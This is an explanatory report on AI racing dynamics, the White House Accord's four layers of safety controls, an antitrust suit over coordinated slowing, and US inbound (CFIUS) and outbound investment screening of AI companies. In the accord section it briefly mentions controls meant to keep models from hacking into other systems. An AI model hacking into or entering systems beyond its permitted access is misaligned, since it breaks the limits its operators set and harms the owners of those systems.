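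A company that halts training risks its lead when a rival is only months behind, so OpenAI's pauses count against the simplest version of the racing theory, in which no company ever stops. But OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, when it already faced embarrassment and possible legal trouble. The most worrying disasters may come without a small warning first. Giving up a few months of lead before any incident would be better evidence of restraint, but the public record shows little sign of companies doing this. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise such a delay, because companies seldom announce their planned release dates.

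### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits:

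1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
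4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that governments might later turn the four layers into law. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

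The third layer resembles the outside evaluation that Amodei proposed, but under the accord auditors check only whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The accord has no provisions on speed, so a company can satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. This is why Gan's model predicts no slowdown. Better controls could make fast development less dangerous, and outside auditors might make it harder for executives to ignore warnings. But the accord doesn't address the fear that a careful company will fall behind. Its signatories are all American, so it also leaves out the Chinese rivals that companies and officials often cite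 as a reason to hurry.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

The companies had a legal reason to avoid the subject of speed. Eleven days before the signing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

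The alleged agreement happened mostly in public, on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and leaders at the other three companies responded favourably. The complaint also cites the July letter in which AI company employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

The plaintiffs object to private coordination between competitors, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This puts developers in an awkward position, because company leaders describe slowing down alone as futile and say coordination could work.

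Filing a lawsuit doesn't show that its claims have merit. Courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and it isn't clear that four executives agreed to anything by praising the same idea on the same day, particularly since none of them named a speed. An explicit limit on training would be easier to challenge. Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting to improve public confidence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

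His worry is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use the meetings to keep prices high or newcomers out. But the law already allows some cooperation. Gan notes that US guidance judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by weighing benefits against harm to competition, instead of banning them outright. Safety standards fit that approach better than limits on release speed do. The accord's commitments don't cover speed, but its regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns.

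A law that set the pace for every American developer would avoid the problem, because companies would be following the government rather than each other. For now, the lawsuit gives company lawyers one more reason to advise against promises specific enough for rivals to check and match.

### When the competitor behind takes more risk

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a wider lead makes a race safer, because the leader can take more care without losing the lead. If competitors who fall behind take more risk, as the experiment tentatively suggests, part of that benefit disappears.

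Suppose two players are level and each has a 50 percent chance of moving unsafely. If a gap of three steps opens between them, the trailing player's chance rises to 71 percent and the leader's falls to 29, according to the experiment's estimate for the round after two safe moves, so the average is still 50 percent. The example shows how a wider lead can shift risk from one competitor to the other without reducing the total, although the exact balance comes from the shape of the statistical model.

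The shift helps if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, but much less if the runner-up's AI can too, a case that Emery and colleagues found riskier. A Chinese developer seven months behind will probably eventually reach any dangerous level of capability that an American one has reached. It may benefit from safety methods published in the meantime, but it may also skip them to catch up.

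Company conduct doesn't settle whether developers that are behind are more reckless. Anthropic was leading when it called for a slower race in September, but earlier in the year it had dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI was close behind when it halted training. The American companies are too close together to show what a developer does when it is far behind. None of this evidence covers a competitor held back by a foreign government, which might take more risks out of resentment, or fewer because it lacked the money and chips.

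A leader's conduct may affect its rivals' safety choices as much as the size of its lead does. In the experiment, a rival's switch from an unsafe move to a safe one lowered the odds that a player would respond with an unsafe move by about as much as falling two steps behind raised them. If companies or countries behave similarly, a leader that visibly slowed down for safety could offset some of the pressure its lead puts on others. But the players saw every move their rival made, while AI developers see only what their rivals choose to disclose.

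## Whether screening foreign investors protects a lead

Screening foreign investors protects a lead only if losing access to knowledge hurts rivals more than losing foreign investment hurts domestic startups. Economists have measured parts of both effects in the United States, mostly in fields other than AI.

### How CFIUS reviews a stake

Suppose a Chinese venture fund offers $20 million for 5 percent of an AI startup in San Francisco and asks for a seat on the board. CFIUS, a committee of government departments chaired by the Treasury, must first establish that it has authority over the deal. For four decades after President Gerald Ford created it in 1975, the committee dealt with investments that gave a foreigner control of an American business. A 5 percent stake would normally have fallen outside its authority.

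The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) closed that gap in August 2018. CFIUS can now review a stake that doesn't give the investor control if it brings a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in important decisions. This applies only if the startup deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Because the investor's access and influence matter more than the size of the stake, the Chinese fund's 5 percent could fall outside the committee's reach again if the fund gave up its board seat and any right to technical briefings or a role in decisions.

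The parties must next find out whether they have to file. Before FIRRMA all filings were voluntary, as Law360's *Foreign Investment in US Biotech Gets Greater Govt Scrutiny* explains, but an investor that didn't file risked CFIUS intervening later. The Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr agreed to sell it in 2019 after CFIUS objected. FIRRMA made some filings compulsory, at first for critical technologies in 27 listed industries. Since October 2020 the main test has been whether the startup would need an American export licence to send its critical technology to the investor. The parties must also file if a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of an investor that is taking 25 percent or more of such a company. An AI startup whose software needs no export licence can therefore often accept a small foreign stake without telling CFIUS.

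Once the parties file, CFIUS has 30 days to assess a short declaration or 45 days to review a full notice. If CFIUS still has doubts after reviewing a full notice, it can investigate for another 45 days and then send the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), over the past five years CFIUS approved about 70 percent of deals within the initial 30- or 45-day period and more than 90 percent in the end.

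CFIUS can attach conditions to its approval. It might let the Chinese fund invest but require an outside monitor and bar the fund from the startup's source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It can suspend a deal during a review, but only the President can prohibit the deal or order the investor to sell. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for a violation as the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal and the value of the investor's stake. CFIUS can also ask about deals that nobody filed and subpoena outsiders who know about them.

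The high approval rate is a poor measure of the committee's influence, because investors who expect a refusal tend to stay away. *Technology Diffusion and National Security-Based Restrictions on Inward FDI*, a study of 1,054 CFIUS reviews, found that American companies controlling key technologies were 81 percent more likely to face intervention than companies that did not innovate. So CFIUS seems to concentrate on the companies with the most technology to leak, though the study doesn't measure how much leakage CFIUS prevented.

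### A fast track for known investors

In May 2025, the Treasury announced a planned Known Investor Program, which would let CFIUS collect information about frequent investors before they propose a deal. The programme carries out the America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of 21 February 2025. The Treasury has piloted the programme with volunteers, and the full version should begin in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

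The proposed entry conditions are strict. An investor would need to have filed at least three deals in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. The government of China, or of another country on the memorandum's list of adversaries, could hold no more than 10 percent of it. A European fund would not qualify if it had even one Chinese citizen on its board or knowingly used equipment from a company on certain US government blacklists.

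Membership would save time but not guarantee approval. The law firm Pillsbury expects frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk to benefit most. The programme should therefore bring a little more allied money to American startups, or bring it sooner, but change little for Chinese investors. Its largest effect on leakage might be indirect, if CFIUS staff spent the time saved on riskier deals.

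### Gulf money in American AI

Gulf states are harder to classify than China or a close ally. They have large sums to invest and good relations with Washington, but they also do business with Chinese technology companies. Their governments have mostly bought minority stakes. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, was one of the first shareholders in the Stargate data-centre project, which OpenAI announced in January 2025. Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in its $13 billion funding round that September.

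A state fund's 1 or 2 percent stake in a frontier developer is far below the 25 percent at which government ownership by itself makes a CFIUS filing compulsory. If the fund gets no board seat and no technical information, the stake may be outside the committee's authority. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it reviewed such a stake.

The best-known case concerns Cerebras, a Californian designer of AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi and the chip designer's largest customer, agreed to buy shares in Cerebras, and the CFIUS review delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The companies made G42's shares non-voting, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the sale. The change limited G42's influence as a shareholder, but G42 was still a large customer, and a customer can learn a lot about a supplier's technology without owning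 shares in the supplier.

### Screening in Britain and the EU

Paine and colleagues count 37 countries that have adopted investment screening since 1995. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 requires investors to notify the government of deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The duty generally begins when a buyer passes 25 percent of the shares or votes. The government can examine a deal up to five years after completion. Germany lowered its threshold for high-tech companies to 20 percent in May 2021.

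The EU's 2019 framework coordinates national reviews, but the European Commission can give only non-binding opinions on them. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to require every member state to have a screening system. The Chinese fund in the example, with a 5 percent stake and a board seat, would fall below both the British and German thresholds. American screening may therefore push some investors towards European startups with similar knowledge.

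### Do foreign shareholders carry knowledge home?

In *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (2020), Akcigit, Ates and colleagues studied 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American startups between 1976 and 2015. They identified when companies from each country first invested in a startup with patents in a given class of technology. They then compared the country's patenting in that class, over the five years before and after that first investment, with its patenting in a similar class where its companies had never invested.

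Patenting followed similar trends in the two classes before the investment. Afterwards, it rose by about 19 percent more in the class where the country had invested. (Akcigit and colleagues also give this figure as 17.1 percent, because their estimate is 0.171 on a logarithmic scale.) The average gain in the number of patent applications was smaller, at 4.7 a year on a base of about 51, or roughly 9 percent, presumably because countries that started with few patents gained most in percentage terms.

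After investing, companies became nearly twice as likely to cite the startup's patents in a given year. Patenting increased more than twice as much in fields close to academic research as in applied ones. The increase was also larger for Chinese investors, at about 49 percent, although that estimate is based on a small number of recent deals.

A promising new field can attract both investment and patents without any knowledge passing through the shareholder. To test for this, Akcigit and colleagues also compared each investing country with a country that did not invest in the same technology, and still found similar gains for the investing country. This comparison accounts for a worldwide boom in a field but not a national one. If the Chinese government decided to promote display screens, Chinese companies would buy into American display startups and file more Chinese display patents, even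 if the startups taught them nothing. Akcigit and colleagues treat their results as suggestive.

Bian, Meier and Xu studied treaties that make it easier for companies to invest across borders. According to Paine and colleagues, the study found that after two countries signed such a treaty, companies patented more of one country's inventions in the other, and the investing country cited and bought more of its partner's patents. Governments seldom sign investment treaties for the sake of one technology, so this evidence is less open to the objection about national plans. But the treaties also encouraged takeovers and joint ventures, which probably pass on more technology than a small venture stake does.

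These studies support the view that investors learn from startups, but they don't test whether screening stops them from doing so. *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance*, Paine's doctoral thesis at MIT, comes closest to testing this. She examined American and Chinese biotechnology startups that worked on similar treatments and had the same Chinese investors. Before FIRRMA, the Chinese startup tended to make progress when the American one did. After FIRRMA, this link weakened and the Chinese startups fell further behind their American counterparts.

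That result could mean that screening cut off a flow of know-how, or only that Chinese investors stopped pairing similar companies in the two countries. It is still better evidence for screening than the patent studies provide, because it covers what happened when the rule changed.

### The price in lost startups

Paine and colleagues also compared the industries FIRRMA affected most with others to measure the law's harm to American startups. Their three main results do not all use the same basis for comparison.

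| What fell after FIRRMA | Size of the fall | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American startups that Chinese venture firms funded | 39% | Affected industries compared with others |
| All startups that received venture funding | 10% | Affected industries |
| American startups backed by US funds with past Chinese partners | 29% | Compared with the same funds' investments abroad |

The overall fall of 10 percent is surprisingly large, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in the affected industries. Suppose that 100 startups would have raised money, ten of them with a Chinese investor. A 39 percent cut removes Chinese money from about four. Even if none of those four found another investor, the total would fall by only 4 percent. Chinese investors would have had to back about 26 of the 100 startups for the direct loss of their money to explain the whole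 fall.

Part of the gap may come from counting funding rounds in one figure and startups in the other. A startup might raise three rounds and have a Chinese investor in only one, so the share of startups with Chinese money was probably higher than the share of rounds. If 15 percent of startups had Chinese money, the direct loss could reach about six startups in 100, which would still leave four unexplained.

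American funds most likely withdrew as well, which would explain the rest. For a 29 percent cut by the Chinese investors' former partners to account for six lost startups in 100, those partners would need to have backed about 21 of the 100. This is plausible, but the calculation is rough because the 29 percent figure compares their American investments with their foreign ones. A fund that kept its American spending constant and invested more in Europe would also show a relative fall.

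Paine's thesis gives two reasons why other investors didn't make up for the lost funding. Venture funds specialise, so a software investor can't easily replace a biotechnology investor. They also rely on partners for more than money. American biotechnology startups with Chinese investors were 22 percent more likely to register a drug trial in China, and some became less attractive to American funds without that route to the Chinese market. Startups that had already taken Chinese money found it harder to raise their next round, especially if they had last raised money some time ago.

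The comparison between industries could exaggerate the national loss. If investors backed 100 startups in the affected industries and 100 in the others, then moved five deals from the first group to the second, the counts would become 95 and 105. The affected industries would appear to have lost almost 10 percent relative to the others, although the country had lost no deals. Such a large shift is unlikely because investors specialise, but some of the missing money may have gone to startups in other fields.

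Chinese investment in American startups began to fall in May 2018, three months before FIRRMA became law, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group cited in Brody's *Chinese Investments in US Startups Drop Amid Wider Scrutiny of Tech Deals*. Investors may have anticipated the law, but tension between the two countries was also rising, and total Chinese direct investment fell from $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018. Comparing industries accounts for a decline that affected all of them equally, but not for one that was sharpest in sensitive technologies. The cost of FIRRMA alone is therefore probably somewhat lower than Paine estimates.

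FIRRMA also seems to have changed which startups received money. Paine measured startups' novelty from the text of their websites and found that funds gave first-round money to less innovative companies after the law. Biotechnology startups with Chinese backers suspended more drug projects, particularly risky ones. So screening affected the direction of research as well as its pace, by favouring more conventional projects. In AI, this could hold back unusual safety methods as easily as dangerous new capabilities.

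### What screening could have done for Kateeva

Kateeva, an American maker of printers for manufacturing display screens that gradually came under Chinese ownership, shows how both problems can arise in one company. According to Akcigit and colleagues, its former chief executive Alain Harrus recalled that many investors found the idea of an independent American equipment maker "preposterous" when all the display factories were in Asia. BOE and TCL, the display makers that led its 2016 funding round, were also its customers.

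Under the law at the time, CFIUS could have reviewed the round only if it gave the Chinese investors control. FIRRMA would also have allowed a review if BOE or TCL had received a board seat or confidential technical information. Kateeva withdrew its planned Nasdaq listing in 2018 and nearly ran out of cash in late 2019. It avoided bankruptcy by borrowing $15 million from a Chinese finance company, and that loan gave Chinese investors control of the board.

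CFIUS had authority over foreign takeovers of control even before FIRRMA, yet control of Kateeva still changed hands, so closing the legal gap for minority stakes would not have been enough. Kateeva also needed another lender, and in 2019 a fairly small loan might have kept control in the United States. Paine and colleagues doubt that governments are good at this kind of rescue. They cite a historical review by the Harvard economist Josh Lerner, who found dozens or even hundreds of failed public venture programmes for each success. But lending to rescue a company that CFIUS already considers sensitive is a narrower task than picking promising startups, and it might fail less often.

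### When the best policy flips

Akcigit and colleagues also built an economic model in which the best policy depends on the security cost of leaks. In the model, foreign money lets the leading country start more companies, which raises growth, but some of the profit goes abroad and foreign competitors catch up faster. The country also bears a security cost equal to χΩ²Y, where Ω measures how many foreign companies hold stakes in domestic ones, Y is national output and χ is a constant. Doubling the number of foreign investors therefore quadruples the security cost at a given level of output.

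Akcigit and colleagues first set χ so that the security cost equals 1.6 percent of GDP, about what the United States spent on developing and deploying nuclear weapons in the five decades after the Second World War. At that cost, the best policy is to cut barriers to foreign corporate investors by 52 percent. When they raised the cost to 2.3 percent, which also covers expenses such as maintaining the weapons, the best policy was to raise barriers. In a $30 trillion economy, these costs are $480 billion and $690 billion a year.

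Akcigit and colleagues regard 2.3 percent as a very high bar and conclude that the United States should probably attract more foreign investment. Their cross-check is less reassuring, because it cites estimates that trade-secret theft costs the American economy between 1 and 3 percent of GDP, a range that includes both of their figures. Most of that theft doesn't involve venture stakes, which supports their conclusion, but past spending on nuclear weapons is a weak guide to the harm a rival could do with leaked AI know-how. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest would choose a much higher figure and support strict screening, while someone who expects AI to spread like other commercial technologies would choose a lower one.

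The value of screening also depends on the gap between the countries. In the model, companies that are far behind have the strongest reason to buy into foreign startups, and companies that have nearly caught up have almost none. Paine and colleagues infer that screening helps most when the gap is moderate, because a follower that is very far behind can't catch up even with help, and one that is very close has little left to learn. A lead of four to nine months in AI models looks small by this standard, although the model measures the gap in productivity steps rather than months. China is further behind in making advanced chips, so screening should do more to protect a lead in chip startups than in companies that train language models.

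### From biotechnology to frontier AI

All of this evidence has limits when applied to frontier AI. The sample that Akcigit and colleagues used ends in 2015, before modern language models existed, and covers only corporate investors, who can probably use what they learn more directly than an ordinary venture fund can. Patents record what companies chose to publish, but much of what a frontier developer wants to protect, such as the details of a training run, never appears in a patent. Leakage from an AI startup could be larger than patents show, or smaller if its methods soon become public anyway.

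Paine's results may not carry over to AI companies either. Her most detailed evidence comes from biotechnology, where Chinese investors brought access to a large drug market. The original list of 27 industries included biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications but had no category for software publishing, so the law may have affected many AI startups less than her figures imply.

Screening out Chinese investors probably does almost no harm to the largest developers, which have plenty of other investors. The benefit is harder to judge, because without screening a Chinese company might offer a very high price for a board seat and the briefings that come with it. Both the harm and the benefit are greater for smaller companies that design chips or build tools for frontier developers, because they need money more and an investor in one of them might learn something about several developers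 at once.

Even perfect enforcement of the present rules would leave some routes open. The rules mainly target the managers of a venture fund, who deal directly with startups, and focus less on the outside investors whose money they manage, which Paine and colleagues warn creates possible ways around the rules. For example, a Chinese investor could put money into an American fund and try to learn about its startups from the managers. The proposed Known Investor questionnaire would cover who sits on a fund's advisory committees and who holds more than 5 percent, but it would apply only to investors that volunteered.

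CFIUS could affect safety more directly through the conditions it sets. If a Gulf state wanted a larger stake in a frontier developer, the committee could require strict limits on who can access the model weights and an outside monitor to check that the developer enforces them. Those measures would also make it harder for criminals or other governments to steal the model. CFIUS couldn't use the same power to require the developer to do general testing for dangerous abilities, because its conditions have to address risks that arise from the foreign investment.

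## Whether limits on American investment slow Chinese AI

The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI. Besides money, an American investor can bring a Chinese startup management advice, introductions to engineers and customers, and a reputation that helps the startup raise more later. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which sets out the outbound investment rule, treats these "intangible benefits" as part of the danger. The rule can slow Chinese AI only if Chinese developers need the money or the help and can't find a good substitute.

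### Who must comply

The outbound rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. They have to check a deal if it gives them shares in a company with ties to China, creates a joint venture or subsidiary there, or puts their money into a foreign fund that might invest there. They also have to check some loans. An American partner at a fund in Singapore can't avoid the rule by approving a forbidden deal in the fund's name, but can stay out of the decision and leave it to colleagues.

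Officials don't review each deal under the programme, which lawyers have nicknamed "reverse CFIUS". The U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* explains that investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is banned, must be reported to Treasury or falls outside the rule. Treasury can hold them responsible for facts that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The maximum civil fine is $368,136, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Treasury can also force the investor to sell.

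For AI, the rule uses two kinds of test, one based on what the system is for and the other on how many calculations the developer used to train it.

| Test | Banned | Allowed with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Designed exclusively for, or intended for, certain uses, mainly military, intelligence and surveillance work | Designed or intended for certain other uses, such as controlling robots |
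| Training, most systems | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| Training, mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ operations |

A notice is far weaker than a ban because the investor can file it up to 30 days after the deal closes, when the startup already has the money.

Some investments are exempt from both tests. Americans can buy publicly traded shares as long as they gain no special rights over the company. They can also put up to $2 million into an investment fund as passive partners, or more if the fund promises not to use their money for deals the rule covers.

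### Which Chinese models cross the line

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, to process each token. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per active parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model afterwards.

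DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 33 times the level for a notice and a third of the level for a ban. The table applies the same formula to other Chinese models, using figures collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Result of the compute test |
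|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Notice |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notice |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Notice |
| Qwen3, 235-billion version (Alibaba) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Notice |

DeepSeek's chip use provides a rough check on the estimate. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, so the estimate implies that each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. That is plausible, at around a third of the chip's top speed at a common level of precision. The estimate leaves out experiments and most later training, but those would have to triple the total for V3 to reach the ban's threshold.

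So the compute test would not have stopped an American fund from buying a stake in the developer of any of these models, although the purpose test might have. DeepSeek-V3 was the base for R1, whose release in January 2025 caused a sharp fall in American technology shares.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a closer case. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If Moonshot kept the same active share as in K2, about 3 percent, K3 has roughly 90 billion active parameters and would cross the ban level after training on 18.6 trillion tokens. Z.ai and Alibaba had already trained smaller models on more tokens than that, so K3 probably crossed the ban level. But this conclusion depends on a guess about K3's design, and an outside investor would also have to guess unless Moonshot supplied the numbers.

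Training a model that exceeds the limit is also cheap. DeepSeek's published cost of $5.576 million for V3 assumes that an hour on one chip costs about $2. At the same price and efficiency, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million. A fixed limit that separated ordinary models from the most advanced ones in 2024 was bound to cover more companies as training budgets grew.

### From compute tests to a flat ban

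Congress wrote the programme into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela and adds hypersonic weapons and supercomputing to the technologies it covers, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*. The act also lets Treasury publish a partial list of restricted companies and requires it to set up a way for investors to ask for advice. Treasury must issue the new regulations by 13 March 2027, and the existing rule stays in force until it does.

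Egan and colleagues expected the act mostly to confirm what Treasury was already doing. The rule Treasury proposed on 22 October 2026 goes much further and would ban American investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). As in the summit texts, the term means AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) notes that the definition covers agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The proposal would also drop the compute tests. Rhodium Group explains that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

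Other changes aim at companies that have moved abroad. A company registered anywhere would count as Chinese if someone in China could direct its management or if its main business activities were there. If an American executive at a foreign company knowingly directed a deal that requires a notice, the executive would personally have to report it. Deals that require only a notice would become illegal if the company or an affiliate appeared on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

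The proposal would still leave out investments of $50,000 or less and many stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). The public can comment until 7 December 2026, so the compute tests still apply in early December.

A flat ban would be easier to enforce, because nobody would need to find out how a startup trained its model. That matters because the programme is small. The COINS Act authorised up to $150 million, but Egan and colleagues report that Treasury's pending budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new staff. But a flat ban would also mean giving up on trying to influence the direction of Chinese AI. Under the current rule, a small startup whose AI reads medical scans can take American money without a filing, while one that builds surveillance tools can't take it at all. A flat ban would bar American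 investment in both, as well as in Chinese companies that make tools for testing whether AI is safe.

### How much American money was there?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 167 American investors took part in 401 investment deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or 17 percent of the 2,299 deals in its data. About nine in ten of the deals with American investors were at the venture capital stage, when investors' advice and contacts are likely to matter most.

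Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the $110 billion Chinese AI companies raised altogether. The $40.2 billion is the full size of every round that had at least one American investor, though people sometimes read it as the amount Americans invested. If an American fund put $10 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supplied the rest, the total would include all $100 million. CSET did not know how much of the total came from Americans.

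The rounds with American participants averaged $100 million, compared with about $37 million for the others, which is why 17 percent of the deals accounted for 37 percent of the money. If Americans supplied between a quarter and half of the money in their rounds, they invested about $10 billion to $20 billion, or 9 to 18 percent of everything Chinese AI companies raised. American investors were important, but even before the rule most of the money probably came from other investors.

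Treasury has since received about 100 notices of investments in Chinese AI and chip companies in the rule's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about 57 a year, coincidentally the same rate as the deals CSET counted. The notices show that the current rule has not ended American investment, but the matching rates don't mean that investment is unchanged, because the notices include chip companies and leave out banned deals, and several investors in the same round may each file one.

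### State funds and the stock market

Dollar funding for Chinese startups of all kinds had been shrinking for years before the rule. Foreign money fell from roughly half of these startups' funding in 2018 to a little over 10 percent, or $6.6 billion, in the first eight months of 2025, according to Nikkei figures republished by KrASIA, an Asian business news site. Foreign investors became more cautious after the Chinese government tightened its control over technology companies around 2020. Later, members of the US Congress raised security concerns about American funds in China, and some funds had to split off their Chinese branches.

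Chinese state investors filled part of the gap. Government-affiliated investment companies joined about 16 percent of funding rounds in early 2025, up from less than 5 percent a decade earlier. Total fundraising has still fallen since 2021, largely because of a lack of dollar funding. But the shortage seems to have been milder in fields the government favours. In 2024, startups in AI, chips, pharmaceuticals and basic materials raised more than those in other industries.

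State investors may have different goals from American ones. An American venture fund wants a profitable sale or stock market listing, while a city government's fund may also want local jobs or progress on a national plan. If the outbound rule pushes Chinese AI companies towards state investors, it could bring them closer to the military and security work that the rule was supposed to hinder. No one has shown that this is happening on a large scale, but Treasury should consider the possibility before banning all AI investment.

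Hong Kong's stock market is another substitute that Americans can still use. Z.ai's shares became publicly traded when it listed there in January 2026, so the outbound rule alone doesn't stop an American fund from buying them. Most purchases on an exchange pay the shares' previous owner, not the company. But Egan and colleagues note that the rule's exception for publicly traded shares also covers later offerings of new shares of the same kind, which do raise money for the company. Ordinary shareholders give a company little advice and few introductions, so the exception fits the theory that American help matters more than American money, but it fits badly with the idea that the money itself is dangerous.

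None of these figures isolates the effect of the outbound rule. The foreign share was already falling, and the rule arrived while American officials were also tightening chip controls. A better test would compare Chinese AI startups that depended on dollar funds before August 2023, when President Biden announced the programme, with similar startups that had always raised money in yuan. If the rule mattered, the first group should afterwards have raised less money, hired fewer people or released models later. Paine's work on FIRRMA made similar comparisons for American startups. The comparison becomes harder from 2026, because the Chinese government then began to limit American money too.

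### Manus, from Beijing to Singapore and back

Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, ran into both governments' rules. Founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, it launched the agent in March 2025. Manus can browse the web, write code and prepare reports with little supervision. It runs on Western language models rather than its own, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026).

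In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million. Treasury began reviewing whether the deal broke the outbound rule, then four months old. A limit on training compute is poorly suited to judging a company that builds on other developers' models. Rhodium Group writes that Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore.

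In July 2025 the company closed its Chinese offices, transferred staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) reports that such moves have become common among Chinese AI companies, partly because of the outbound rule. Pension funds and other large investors worry about exposure to China, so they press venture funds, which then ask startups to leave the country. Investors' contracts may require key staff to relocate or the company to block Chinese users. Some contracts let investors sell their shares back if a regulator intervenes.

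By December 2025 Manus had reached $100 million in annual revenue, and Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". At that point the outbound rule had arguably done more for American AI than intended, because it had helped push a successful team out of China and into an American developer.

China's commerce ministry began looking into the deal in January 2026, and by March the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to the Financial Times. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Morgan Lewis calls it the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment review to undo an international AI deal.

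The NDRC considered where the engineers had developed the technology rather than where the company was registered. It could not rely on export controls, because China's list of restricted technologies did not specifically mention AI agents or language models. The investment review covers any important information technology that may affect national security, and it lets officials reverse a deal that has already closed. Later, in October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models and agents, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but moving the underlying technology abroad would face more scrutiny.

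Meta cut its ties with Manus in June, and in August Manus said it would become independent again. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang, 2026) called this a rare reversal of a major international technology deal. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that, as part of the separation, Manus told some users it would delete whatever they had produced since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase.

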